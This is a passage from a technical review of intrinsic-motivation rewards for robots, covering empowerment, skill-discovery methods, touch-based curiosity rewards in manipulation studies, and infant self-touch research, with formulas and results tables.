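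If the faulty sensor flickers whatever the arm does, its reading carries 0 bits of information about the arm's actions. If it fires on half of the taps and never otherwise, as in the earlier sections, a signal means that the arm tapped. The arm sends the most information by tapping two times out of five. The sensor then fires a fifth of the time, so H(S) is 0.72 bits. Each tap leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the sensor will fire, or 0.4 bits on average. The difference is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits.

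Noise that the agent triggers gives it some empowerment, but not much. A remote control that switches a television to a random picture gives at most one bit, because the agent controls only whether the picture changes. If the remote had a button for each of 30 channels, it would give log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. A prediction-error reward from that television would fade once the agent knew the pictures, but an empowerment reward would still favor staying beside it.

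### Mastery keeps the score high

Salge and colleagues contrast empowerment with rewards for learning, which compare new information with the agent's past. Empowerment depends on the agent's present state and possible futures, so it can give the agent a reason to act even when it has nothing new to learn. For example, the forearm still gives the arm 3 bits of empowerment after a thousand presses.

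Practice can even raise the score, because the program has to estimate empowerment from a world model, and a poor model makes outcomes look random. If the model gives each press a 50% chance of landing on the intended point and divides the rest equally among the other seven points, the estimate is 0.6 bits. It rises to 2.25 bits at 90% and 2.89 bits at 99%. Above about 86%, the forearm scores higher than a block that the arm can control perfectly. As the model of the forearm improves, a learning-progress reward would move the arm on to other things, while an empowerment reward would increasingly favor staying with the forearm.

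The same effect could keep the arm away from a block it doesn't yet understand. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake an unexplored state for a noisy one and avoid it, even though exploring it would give more empowerment in the long run.

A robot with a rich and reliable sense of its own body could therefore keep getting its highest empowerment scores from its body after it has stopped learning. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiments below do not test an agent that can touch its own skin. Klyubin and colleagues did recognize that a signal an agent makes for itself would count. They imagine an animal in complete darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

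*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a related result for a simple machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display on and lets the agent control the digit shown. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. But controlling the digit gives one bit of empowerment, and a display that is off gives none. Every policy that maximises empowerment over the long run therefore chooses play mode. The proof concerns ideal policies and a display rather than a body, but the agent can likewise control the readings from a familiar forearm and has nothing left to learn from them.

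Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so a robot stuck in this way might hold its hand still over its forearm and get the same score as if it kept rubbing its arm. An experimenter who looked only for repeated touching would miss this.

### Choosing what counts as an outcome

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note that empowerment measures both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. The designer's choice of sensors can therefore change where the agent goes.

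Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, showed this on an endless grid. At each step, the agent could stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. In five steps it could reach 61 cells, so if it sensed only its own position, its empowerment was log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that the agent could push. An agent that didn't sense the box still had 5.93 bits in every cell. For an agent that did sense it, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because five steps could produce about 221 combinations of agent and box positions.

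A designer could use the same choice to remove self-contact from the reward. If S includes the block's position but not the skin, the forearm gives 0 bits and the block still gives 2. The robot would then have no reason to explore its skin, even when it was new.

Leaving the body out of the calculation isn't always necessary, because objects can add to what the body provides. Suppose the calculation covers two actions, so that the arm can push the block and then press its forearm. With four block positions and eight touch points, it can produce at least 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. If the block is out of reach, it has only the 3 bits from its forearm. The forearm is always available, so going to the block adds at least 2 bits. This weakens the argument that an empowered robot would stay with its own body, but only for a robot that plans far enough ahead and can calculate the difference accurately.

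### Looking further ahead

The number of actions in the sequence also matters because some effects last longer than others. The pressure on the forearm disappears when the hand lifts, while a block stays where the arm left it. If each push moves the block one square in one of four directions, the block can be in any of (n + 1)² positions after n pushes. Two pushes give nine possible positions, more than the eight touch points.

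The table gives the empowerment in bits for each option, if the arm stays with that option throughout.

| Option | One action | Five actions, final reading only | Five actions, every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor that flickers whatever the arm does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor that fires on half of the taps | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Press own forearm | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Push the block | 2 | 5.2 | 10 |

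If only the final reading counts, a longer sequence favours the block. It should favour tools for the same reason. A key may do nothing when a robot picks it up, but several steps later it lets the robot into another room.

The advantage disappears if every reading along the way counts. The arm can then produce 8⁵ different sequences of touches but only 4⁵ sequences of block positions, so the forearm gives more empowerment at any horizon. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition allows this, since it can use a series of readings, or the agent's memory, in place of the final reading. A designer who gives a robot a memory of recent touches could therefore unintentionally make self-contact more attractive.

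Klyubin and colleagues also varied the horizon in a maze of 100 cells, with an agent that sensed its position. With a horizon of one step, empowerment depended only on the walls around the agent's cell. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so the agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst starting point and 85 from the best. The best cells were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze.

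### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In those grids, the agent could gain empowerment only by moving to a better place or reaching the box. Salge and colleagues (2014) tested agents that could also change their surroundings, in a world of blocks modelled on the game *Minecraft*. The agents could move, pick up a neighbouring block, put it down or destroy it, and could carry one block at a time. For each of an agent's 12 possible actions, the program sampled 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations where they ended. The agent then took the action with the highest count. The agent had a perfect model of the world, so the experiments involved no learning.

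The first experiment put three kinds of agent in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. A flying agent dug down and destroyed blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built structures like staircases to reach the upper levels. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got back out of a hole, though its score still included the places it could have reached by digging. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) reports that an agent choosing its actions at random left a similar world almost unchanged.

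In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world. Touching lava killed the agent, and a dead agent's actions had no effect, so its empowerment was zero. The agent usually took a block from the ground, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It needed no separate reward for building a bridge, because each step towards one increased the number of places it could reach.

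In the last experiment, lava spread over the surface. Most agents survived by standing on a small island of earth. Others dug a cave and sealed it above themselves, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

These agents changed their surroundings because the program counted only their location, not their arms or skin, and they could raise their scores only by gaining access to more places. They stopped exploring once they had enough access. In a typical run, the climbing agent's score rose until about turn 700, and then the agent mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. On the smallest islands, the agent sometimes did nothing. We would expect both behaviors from a reward that doesn't fade, although neither agent was stimulating its own body.

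### Estimates that cannot see the block

The sampling was necessary because 12 actions allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of length 15. The probability that at least one of m random sequences ends in outcome s is 1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ, where p(s) is the chance that a single one does. With 1,000 samples, the program almost always finds an outcome reached by one sequence in 100, but has only about a 10% chance of finding an outcome reached by one in 10,000.

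Salge and colleagues see some benefit in this, because outcomes that many sequences reach are harder to lose. But it could discourage tool use, since many random arm movements end in contact with the robot's own body, while very few pick up a key and open a door with it.

A detailed sense of posture causes another problem. Suppose an arm has seven joints and can sense ten angles for each. It then has ten million possible postures, or about 23 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 samples can never exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If random movements spread evenly over the postures, almost every sample ends in a different one. The estimate is then about 10 bits whether or not the block is within reach, so the program can't detect what the block would add.

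With continuous sensors and no noise, even a microscopic change in a joint angle would count as a new outcome, and empowerment could be infinite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* says that noise limits the resolution of real bodies, so a program has to include a realistic amount of noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions' effect as linear around the expected path and adds noise to the sensors. Water-filling, an established method, then divides a limited amount of action power among the directions where it has the most effect. A matrix selects which parts of the final state count, so the designer can exclude the joints and keep the block.

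### Skills that are only postures

Neural networks can estimate empowerment without counting outcomes. In Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method, a network learns to infer the agent's action sequence from its result. The easier the inference, the more information the result contains about the actions. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, explain that this gives a lower bound on empowerment. But the sequences are fixed in advance, so the agent can't correct a movement halfway through.

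Variational Intrinsic Control, a later method, replaces action sequences with skills. The agent draws a label z, follows a policy that depends on the label and reacts to what happens, and tries to reach a final state that reveals which label it drew. Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN, uses every state along the way. Its reward is essentially

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that a learned classifier gives to the correct label after seeing state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. As *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes, DIAYN also rewards varied actions within each skill.

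With eight equally likely labels, the reward from the classifier can't exceed 3 bits per step. The arm can reach that maximum by holding its hand on a different point of its forearm for each label. It would get no more by crossing the room eight different ways. Unlike the state-based empowerment score, this reward makes the arm carry out the behaviour, so the hand would actually touch the forearm.

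*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) repeats a common complaint that such methods tend to learn static skills, and connects this with poor coverage of the possible states. This is the posture problem, in which a robot may learn skills that a classifier can easily tell apart but are little more than different ways of standing still. Viteri and colleagues found a related theoretical limit. In a five-state example, one action revealed an unknown fact about how the world worked, but the best possible DIAYN skills took that action at most half of the time.

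Many later methods reward distance as well as difference. According to *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), they map states to a space that preserves a chosen kind of distance, such as the time needed to get from one state to another. METRA, one of the best known, rewards a skill for travelling far in its own direction through that space. The reward for a step from s to s′ has the form z · (φ(s′) − φ(s)), where φ is the learned map and z is now a direction. Holding a pose gives zero reward. The points on a forearm are only a few movements apart, so moving between them should give little, while pushing a block across a table could give much more. A slow arm could still get a substantial reward for stretching, because a posture that takes many steps to reach counts as far away.

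Designers can also divide the state into factors. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes a method called DUSDi, which applies DIAYN to each factor separately and penalises skills that affect the wrong factor. The skill labels for the block would then give no reward for arm poses. But someone has to choose the factors, much as with rewards for influencing objects.

### Ants, balls and grippers

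Ji and colleagues use skills to estimate empowerment, treating a state as good if an agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from it. One policy learns the skills, and a second learns to reach the states from which the first can carry out the most.

One test of the choice of sensors used a simulated four-legged ant in an arena with a ball. When all 42 coordinates counted, including the joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. From there its skills took it in many directions, so it could score highly without the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions.

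The ant in the first version walked to the centre, so it was not stuck on its own joints. A variant came closer to degenerate self-stimulation. Its classifier estimated the skill's information given the starting state, as the definition of empowerment requires. When all 42 coordinates counted, the ant's policies learned small perturbations that the classifier could distinguish, and they scored high without any meaningful behaviour. Ji and colleagues don't identify which coordinates were perturbed, so this is not clear evidence of self-stimulation. The variant worked when only the ball counted.

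Ji and colleagues also restricted the sensors in their other tests. A simulated gripper, whose reward depended only on the positions of three cubes, moved behind the cubes and stayed where it could knock them in different directions. In *Crafter*, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, the reward depended only on the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because control over them would include the ability to make them worse. After a billion steps, the agent typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. They report that the best earlier result for intrinsic exploration was about 5.5.

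In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimated empowerment from recordings of simulated agents. It was highest around a ball that an ant could kick, and it collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. In recordings of a robot arm, empowerment rose as the gripper approached and grasped a cube. It then fell while the arm carried the cube through the air, because the gripper had fewer options when it had to stay closed to keep control of the cube.

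Garg and colleagues also recognised that empowerment, added as an ordinary reward, could keep an agent from leaving a high-scoring state. They instead based the bonus on a network trained to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on a path, before or after the current step, so the agent lost no bonus by moving on. They also reduced the bonus to zero over the first half of training, a decline that the formula itself does not produce. With this bonus, agents learned goal-reaching tasks faster or better in five combinations of task and recorded data. In the others, they did about as well as without it.

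Their method might also help with self-contact. If a robot can reach its forearm at any time, the empowerment this provides would add the same amount to every path, so the robot would have no reason to stay with its own body. Garg and colleagues did not test this, and their agents had no whole-body touch.

There is much less evidence from physical robots. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* notes that most work on skill discovery remains in simulation, and describes running skills learned from intrinsic rewards on a real robot. The training also included terms for movement style and safety, and weights for the different factors. These choices also shaped the robot's behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the skill reward alone would have left the robot in a set of safe, distinguishable poses.

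## Touch rewards in robot manipulation

A robot has to touch an object before it can push, grasp or lift it, but a robot that moves at random spends most of its training with its hand in empty air. Some designers therefore base its intrinsic reward on touch. However, a touch sensor on a gripper also responds to the table and to the gripper's other finger. Some researchers reward self-contact on purpose, to make a robot learn about its own skin, but in manipulation it is usually a distraction. How long the distraction lasts depends on how the program turns the sensor's reading into a reward.

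### Rewards for force

Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation*, rewarded a simulated robot arm for building up a minimum amount of contact in each episode. If fₜ is the force on the gripper's sensors at step t, the intrinsic reward is

r = 1 if f₀ + f₁ + … + fₜ > ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε was 10 newtons for pushing an object to a target or picking it up and placing it there, and 3 newtons for knocking a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach. The arm also received a task reward while the object was at the target. The task reward had a weight of 0.75 and the touch reward had a weight of 0.25.

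Once the total passes the threshold, the arm gets the touch reward at every remaining step of the episode, even if it lets go. It then gains nothing by continuing to press and can work on the task. This limits the harm self-contact could do, because a robot would only need to press its own finger briefly. But the reward doesn't fade across episodes as the press becomes familiar, so the robot could start every episode by pressing its finger again.

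The formula also doesn't depend on what the gripper is touching. In the four-option example, if each press of the forearm and each push of the block registers 2 newtons, the sixth press or the sixth push passes the threshold of 10. The arm would tend to use whatever was closest, since passing the threshold ten steps sooner gives it ten more rewards. Vulin and colleagues found that sensor placement was crucial to preventing this kind of exploitation, such as pushing on the table.

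The paper predicts that the method will work on real robots because sensor noise should stay below the threshold. That is plausible for a single reading, but the formula adds up readings across steps. A sensor that always reads 0.1 newtons too high would pass 10 newtons after about 100 steps without touching anything.

In simulation, adding the touch reward to hindsight experience replay sped up learning. Hindsight replay lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the place where the object ended up as the goal. The agent learns little this way until it moves the object, and the touch reward leads it to do that sooner. Vulin and colleagues also sampled experiences after contact more often during training. With both changes, the arm learned each task in roughly 800 to 1,200 episodes, much faster than with hindsight replay alone. Giving the agent the force readings without rewarding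 contact usually made no difference.

### Rewards for changing a sensor's reading

Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, reduced each sensor to a single number z with a known minimum and maximum. They then used two kinds of reward:

target reward = 1 − |zₜ − ẑ| / (z_max − z_min)

change reward = α(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) / (z_max − z_min)

Here ẑ is the reading the agent should reach, usually the minimum or maximum. The sign α is 1 if the agent should raise the reading and −1 if it should lower it.

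Each reward trains a separate policy, called an intention. The intentions take turns controlling the robot for 200 steps at a time, and the policy for the outside task learns from all the data they collect. If one intention learned only to press the table, it would waste its turns, but the task policy would get no reward for it.

For a touch sensor that is either on or off, the "on" target gives a reward of 1 at every step of contact. This reward never fades, so touching a table, a finger or a familiar block would give the maximum reward for as long as contact lasted. The change reward gives 1 for making contact and −1 for breaking it, so repeated tapping adds up to zero. The same kind of cancellation keeps an agent with a learning-progress reward from gaining reward by forgetting and relearning.

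The negative half of the change reward was essential. Hertweck and colleagues also applied these rewards to camera images, with z as the average position of the pixels of a chosen colour. When they rewarded changes in the intended direction without penalising opposite changes, the agent quickly learned to move its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block and receiving a reward each time. A touch reward without the penalty would encourage similar behaviour, with the robot tapping a table or its own finger.

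Even with the penalty, when much of the background had the same colour as the block, the agent covered coloured pixels with its arm and gripper instead of moving the block. A penalty for the opposite change stops an agent from earning the reward repeatedly by going back and forth, but the agent can still earn it once in the wrong way.

Hertweck and colleagues trained a real arm to lift a block, using four intentions for moving the colour average and two for switching the touch sensor on and off. For safety, the program ended an episode with no reward if the force at the wrist stayed above 20 newtons for more than three steps. The robot first pushed the block around, then learned to move it to the sides of its basket, where it got its first touch rewards. It was lifting the block reliably after about 9,000 episodes, or six days.

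The program counted a lift as successful if the touch sensor was on and the gripper was at least 15 centimetres up. If closing the empty gripper could set off the sensor, the robot could have earned the reward by raising the gripper with nothing in it. The robot learned to lift the block, so the sensor probably did not respond to the gripper's own fingers.

In a simulated version with two blocks, the robot had 22 intentions, including some for moving each joint to its minimum or maximum angle. Those rewards never fade, so the robot could keep getting them by holding a posture, but it still learned to lift. A scheduler that learned which intentions led to task rewards may have helped, because it could give unhelpful ones fewer turns.

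### Penalties for hard contact

A reward for force can damage the robot or the object. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised sudden increases in force. They define the impact at a fingertip as

m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

and the penalty as −(1 − a)m, summed over the fingertips, where a = 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2))) expresses how acceptable the impact is. A jump from 0 to 5 newtons in one step costs about 5. Reaching 5 newtons in ten equal steps costs only about 0.24 in total.

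The experiments used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 20 motors, both in simulation and on the physical hand. The hand received a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With the task reward alone, the simulated hand learned quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty added, it stopped touching anything, because it received penalties before it discovered the task reward.

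A penalty of this kind would suppress forceful self-contact, but it would suppress useful contact as well. Huang and colleagues therefore added a curiosity reward. One version rewarded errors in predicting the hand's next joint positions, velocities and touch readings. The other rewarded errors in predicting the penalty itself:

r = a′ × (−ln p − penalty) if the penalty is below 0, and r = 0 otherwise

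Here p is the probability density that an ensemble of five networks assigned to the penalty that occurred, and a′ is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. The hand therefore gets a curiosity reward mainly for gentle contact and still receives most of the penalty for hard contact.

In simulations with an impact penalty and no task, a hand that was curious about its own dynamics explored interesting finger positions but touched little, while one that was curious about the penalty touched things gently. Only curiosity about the penalty worked well on both the ordinary block and a fragile one that broke under impacts above 3 newtons.

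On the real hand, the agent with the broader curiosity reward kept exploring the hand's complicated dynamics and struggled to learn the pressing task. This resembles self-stimulation, but the agent may still have been learning from it.

Curiosity about the penalty could reward a thumb pressing on a finger, since the formula includes any impact at a fingertip. Whether a familiar press keeps earning reward depends on noise. Suppose the networks have learned all they can about a gentle contact, but its penalty still varies along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then −ln p averages ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is positive when σ is above about 0.24 and negative below that. If a′ is close to 1, the hand would therefore stop seeking a familiar touch with a steady reading but could keep returning to one with a noisy reading.

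### A mismatch between sight and touch

Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, rewarded a robot when an object did not feel the way it looked. One network turns the current camera image into features and predicts the current touch reading from them. Another predicts the next image features from the current features and the robot's action. The reward combines their errors:

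r = (1 − λ) × touch error + λ × visual error

where λ is between 0 and 1. Each error is the distance between the predicted and actual values.

The robot was a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper and a force and torque sensor on each finger. It first explored with the intrinsic reward alone, then trained on a task. There were four settings:

- In *playing*, the robot had a cube and no goal.
- In *pushing*, it had to bring an object within 7 centimetres of a target.
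- In *opening*, it had to open a cabinet door by at least 30 degrees.
- In *pick-up*, it had to lift an object 5 centimetres above the table.

The table gives averages for three versions of curiosity, all of which rewarded visual prediction error. One also rewarded the error in predicting touch from sight, and another also rewarded the error in predicting the next touch reading from the current one. "Force variance" is the variance of the force and torque readings over an episode, which Rajeswar and colleagues used to measure contact.

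| Task and measure | Touch from sight | Next touch from touch | Vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing: success while exploring | 40.3% | 29.1% | 18.7% |
| Pushing: success after task training | 73.3% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| Pushing: steps needed | 57.8 | 87.6 | 95.2 |
| Pushing: force variance | 248 | 210 | 203 |
| Opening: success while exploring | 66.9% | 35.5% | 8.3% |
| Opening: success after task training | 98.3% | 57.1% | 11.4% |
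| Opening: steps needed | 23.3 | 97.1 | 199.3 |
| Opening: force variance | 600 | 288 | 44 |
| Pick-up: success while exploring | 6.3% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Pick-up: success after task training | 89.1% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| Pick-up: steps needed | 30.5 | 33.8 | 42.2 |
| Pick-up: force variance | 981 | 984 | 952 |
| Playing: force variance | 388 | 267 | 63 |

Predicting touch from sight gave the highest success rate in every task. The difference was largest with the door, which the robot opened in two thirds of episodes before it had received any reward for doing so. Predicting touch from sight also worked better than predicting touch from touch, which suggests that the link between the senses matters, not just the added touch sensor.

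#### When the robot stopped moving

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two errors. With a large λ, the robot moved objects more by the end of training but touched them less. With a small λ, it became inactive while still satisfying the objective. A value around 0.5 was a reasonable compromise.

Suppose holding the gripper still against something produces a touch error of 1 and no visual error, because nothing in the picture moves. Waving it in empty air produces a visual error of 1 and no touch error. Pushing a block produces 0.6 of each, so its reward is 0.6 whatever λ is. Holding still gives a reward of 1 − λ, which is more than pushing gives if λ is below 0.4. Waving gives λ, which is more than pushing gives if λ is above 0.6.

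Both alternatives should lose their reward as the networks learn, but the touch error may never disappear, because a camera image doesn't always show how hard a gripper is pressing. If the robot presses a table sometimes with 1 newton and sometimes with 5, and the image looks the same both times, the best prediction is off by 2 newtons on average. The robot would get the same reward for pressing its own finger or a block it already knows well.

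The touch reading also included five positions among its 11 numbers, three for the gripper and two for its fingers. If the error included all 11 numbers, the robot could have earned a little reward without touching anything, by moving its gripper to places where the network predicted the gripper's position poorly.

### Object movement as a check on contact

Rajeswar and colleagues measured how much the object moved as well as how much the force readings varied. They measured movement as the variance of the angle for the door and the variance of position for other objects. They explain that an agent can satisfy the objective by staying in passive contact with an object or by moving it in subtle, pointless ways.

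The pick-up results illustrate why contact alone is a poor measure of exploration. Force variance was almost the same for all three kinds of curiosity, between 952 and 984, but before task training, the robot with visual curiosity lifted the object in only 1.3% of episodes, about a fifth as often as the robot that predicted touch from sight.

Force variance would also be high for a robot that kept tapping the table, or that kept opening and closing an empty gripper if the fingers pressed together. Neither action moves the object, so the two measures together help to distinguish contact with the object from other contact. However, they would not distinguish a robot that squeezed a block without moving it from one that tapped the table.

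Object movement is also an imperfect measure of learning. A robot could learn a good deal by stroking a heavy object or pressing it in different places without moving it. It could also knock a familiar block back and forth long after it had learned to predict the result, much as one of the simulated infants described earlier batted a ball between its arms.

### Uncertainty about touch

Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, used model disagreement instead of prediction error. Their method, TACEX, calculates it separately for each sense:

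r = ω_v‖σ_v‖ + ω_t‖σ_t‖ + ω_z‖σ_z‖

Here σ_v is the disagreement about vision, σ_t is the disagreement about touch, and σ_z is the disagreement about a learned summary of the robot's state. Each ω is a weight the designer chooses, and ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the disagreement.

The usual approach combines the disagreement for all inputs into one number, so touch can have almost no effect on the reward. If the disagreement is 1 for vision and 0.2 for touch, the combined size is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, so touch adds only 2%. With separate terms of equal weight, the total is 1.2 and touch adds 20%. If all the other terms have a weight of zero, the whole reward comes from touch.

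The touch readings are force maps, which record pressure and sideways forces at many points on the gripper's fingers. A block held by its edge therefore produces a different map from one held in the middle, even if the total force is the same.

#### One object and four objects

In the first experiment, a simulated gripper explored a scene with a single object and received no task reward. Iten and colleagues measured the share of steps the gripper spent grasping. They then trained a separate policy to pick up and place the object, using only the recorded experience.

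The robots rewarded for disagreement about touch grasped the object more often than those rewarded only for disagreement about other things, which rarely engaged with it. The touch-rewarded robots also interacted with the object more than an agent trained directly on picking and placing. Policies trained on their data tended to do better, though Iten and colleagues state this cautiously and had five runs per version.

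They then put four objects in the scene and measured how the robot divided its grasps among them. If pᵢ is the share of grasps that went to object i, the effective number of objects is 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The result is 1 if the robot grasps only one object, 2 if it divides its grasps equally between two, and 4 if it grasps all four equally often.

A robot rewarded only for disagreement about touch had an effective number of objects close to 1. Adding visual disagreement to the reward raised this to about 2. The touch-only robot produced slightly better data for picking and placing, which involved only one object, so designers should weight the two rewards according to what the exploration is for.

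The robot that settled on one object may still have been learning new grips, in which case it wasn't stuck and its reward was doing what the designers intended. Or the objects may have felt so similar that practice with one made the models agree about the others. The robot may also have had too little reason to try an object it had never felt, while visual disagreement made the other objects attractive from a distance. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to plot the disagreement for each object over time and test the models on new grasps.

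The formula treats the table, the gripper's own fingers and a familiar object alike, and the reward for touching any of them should fade with practice. It should fade quickly for closing an empty gripper, since the two fingers meet in much the same way every time. A mixed reward could last longer, because the robot might still be learning how the contact looks.

#### Steering a pretrained model

Iten and colleagues also used the method with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The model generates each movement from random noise. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small network to choose the noise, which let it select among the movements the model could produce. Only the small network received touch readings, and it was trained with a reward for disagreement added to the task reward.

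The tests covered eight simulated tasks that involve contact, such as putting a bottle of ketchup in a tray, with ten runs each. The best results usually came from versions that included disagreement about touch. The benefit varied, and the extra reward could be a distraction where the pretrained model already explored enough.

In a closer comparison on five of the tasks, rewarding disagreement about both touch and vision gave the highest average final success on each one. Two control versions, which both did worse, added all the forces on the gripper into one number. One used that number as the reward, much as Vulin and colleagues rewarded force, and the other rewarded disagreement about it. Their lower success suggests that it helps to know where on the finger the contact is, although the visual part of the combined reward may account for some of the difference.

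A robot has less opportunity for self-stimulation in these tests than when it learns from scratch. The pretrained model learned from demonstrations of useful behaviour, so few of the movements available to the small network are likely to press the gripper against itself or the table for no reason.

### Counting contacts with the object

The rewards above use touch readings without identifying what caused them. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the object's surface into regions and counts how often each finger has touched each region. The score for a contact shrinks with repetition, as the count bonus described earlier does. The program averages the scores over the fingers and rewards the hand only when the average exceeds the best so far in the episode, so holding the same grip brings no further reward.

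The program registers a contact only if a point on the finger is within half a centimetre of the object and the force is above 0.01 newtons, so pressing the table or another finger normally earns no contact reward. In principle, though, a finger that pressed on its neighbour while hovering just above the object would probably meet both conditions.

A separate reward draws the fingers towards regions they have rarely touched. This reward, too, applies only to improvements within an episode, so the robot can't keep earning it by hovering near the object.

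The count-based reward can fade too soon if the same contact is useful in different situations. In a test where a box had to go in opposite directions from two starting positions, a hand with one overall count succeeded 18% of the time. Liu and colleagues raised this to 100% by keeping separate counts for different positions of the object and the goal. They acknowledge that the method is still poorly suited to tasks where the hand must repeat the same contact each time the object returns to the same state.

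Liu and colleagues compared their method with a later version of Rajeswar and colleagues' curiosity reward on seven simulated tasks, most of which used a four-fingered hand. Average success was 86% with the contact counts, 58% with the task reward alone and 56% with the curiosity reward, which is based on the error in predicting touch. They attribute the last result to the sudden changes in force when a finger makes or breaks contact, which are hard to predict. The hands also received the task reward from the beginning, whereas the earlier robots first explored without it. Even so, the comparison suggests that a touch reward that works for a gripper may not help a hand with many fingers.

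This protection requires giving the program the object's shape and position, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder to get in a real room. For a test on a real robot, Liu and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate 1,000 successful simulated attempts, using camera data and the robot's joint positions. It uncovered a target object in a cluttered row in 23 of 30 trials and moved it to the goal in 10. The policy trained without contact counts uncovered the object in 11 trials and moved it to the goal in 1.

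### Missing records of self-contact

None of these six studies reports self-contact separately from contact with objects in its main results. Huang and colleagues recorded the largest impact in each simulated trial, but that would include a finger hitting the thumb as well as the block. Iten and colleagues recorded which object the gripper grasped, so their data can show that it preferred one object to the others, but not how often it closed on itself. *ContactExplorer* excludes self-contact from its contact counts by design, so the robot gets no reward for touching itself, but the study also did not count how often it did so.

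The hardware may explain some of the omission. A two-fingered gripper on an arm without skin can sense contact with itself in only a few ways, so its success at grasping is weak evidence about a body covered in touch sensors. The five-fingered hand that Huang's group used can touch itself in many more ways, and it favored interesting finger positions, so the missing record matters more there.

Sensor faults are also largely untested. Iten and colleagues say they did not examine noise, calibration drift or wear, and their experiments don't establish whether disagreement can distinguish these from real uncertainty about contact. A worn fingertip could have the same effect as the drifting sensor described earlier. Iten and colleagues also leave real robots and multi-fingered hands to later work, and note that curiosity about touch does not by itself keep forces safe or prevent the robot from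 handling the wrong object.

Recording self-contact should not be difficult in simulation, because a physics simulator has to determine which surfaces meet to calculate the forces between them. An experimenter could label each contact as hand against object, hand against table or hand against hand, and plot the average reward for each over training. On a real hand, the joint angles and finger shapes would give a reasonable estimate of when two fingers were touching.

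## Self-touch and hand-watching in simulated infants and humanoid robots

Unlike most designers of robot hands, researchers who build simulated infants often reward self-touch and hand-watching on purpose. They can compare the results with real babies, who do both in their first months and later watch their hands less.

### Where babies touch themselves

Self-touch begins before birth. *Goal-directed tactile exploration for body model learning through self-touch* (Gama, Shcherban and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which fetuses first touched their most sensitive areas, mainly the face but also the soles of the feet. From about 26 weeks, they also touched their thighs, legs and knees.

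After birth, infants' self-touch tends to spread from the head downwards. Thomas and colleagues, whose work Gama and colleagues review, recorded infants from birth to six months and found that they mostly touched their heads and trunks at first, then their hips, legs and eventually feet. DiMercurio and colleagues followed infants from three to nine weeks of age and found no consistent difference between the head and the trunk, so the downward order is clearer over the first six months than over the first two.

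Mannella, Santucci and colleagues (2018), in *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals*, note that the infants in Thomas's study at first moved closed fists around their shoulders and touched themselves incidentally. From about 12 weeks they also used their palms, which made the touching look more like exploration. Other researchers have attached small buzzers to infants' skin to see which places they can reach deliberately. Infants could reach a buzzer on the chin or above the mouth from about two months, but couldn't reach one on the elbow until about nine months.

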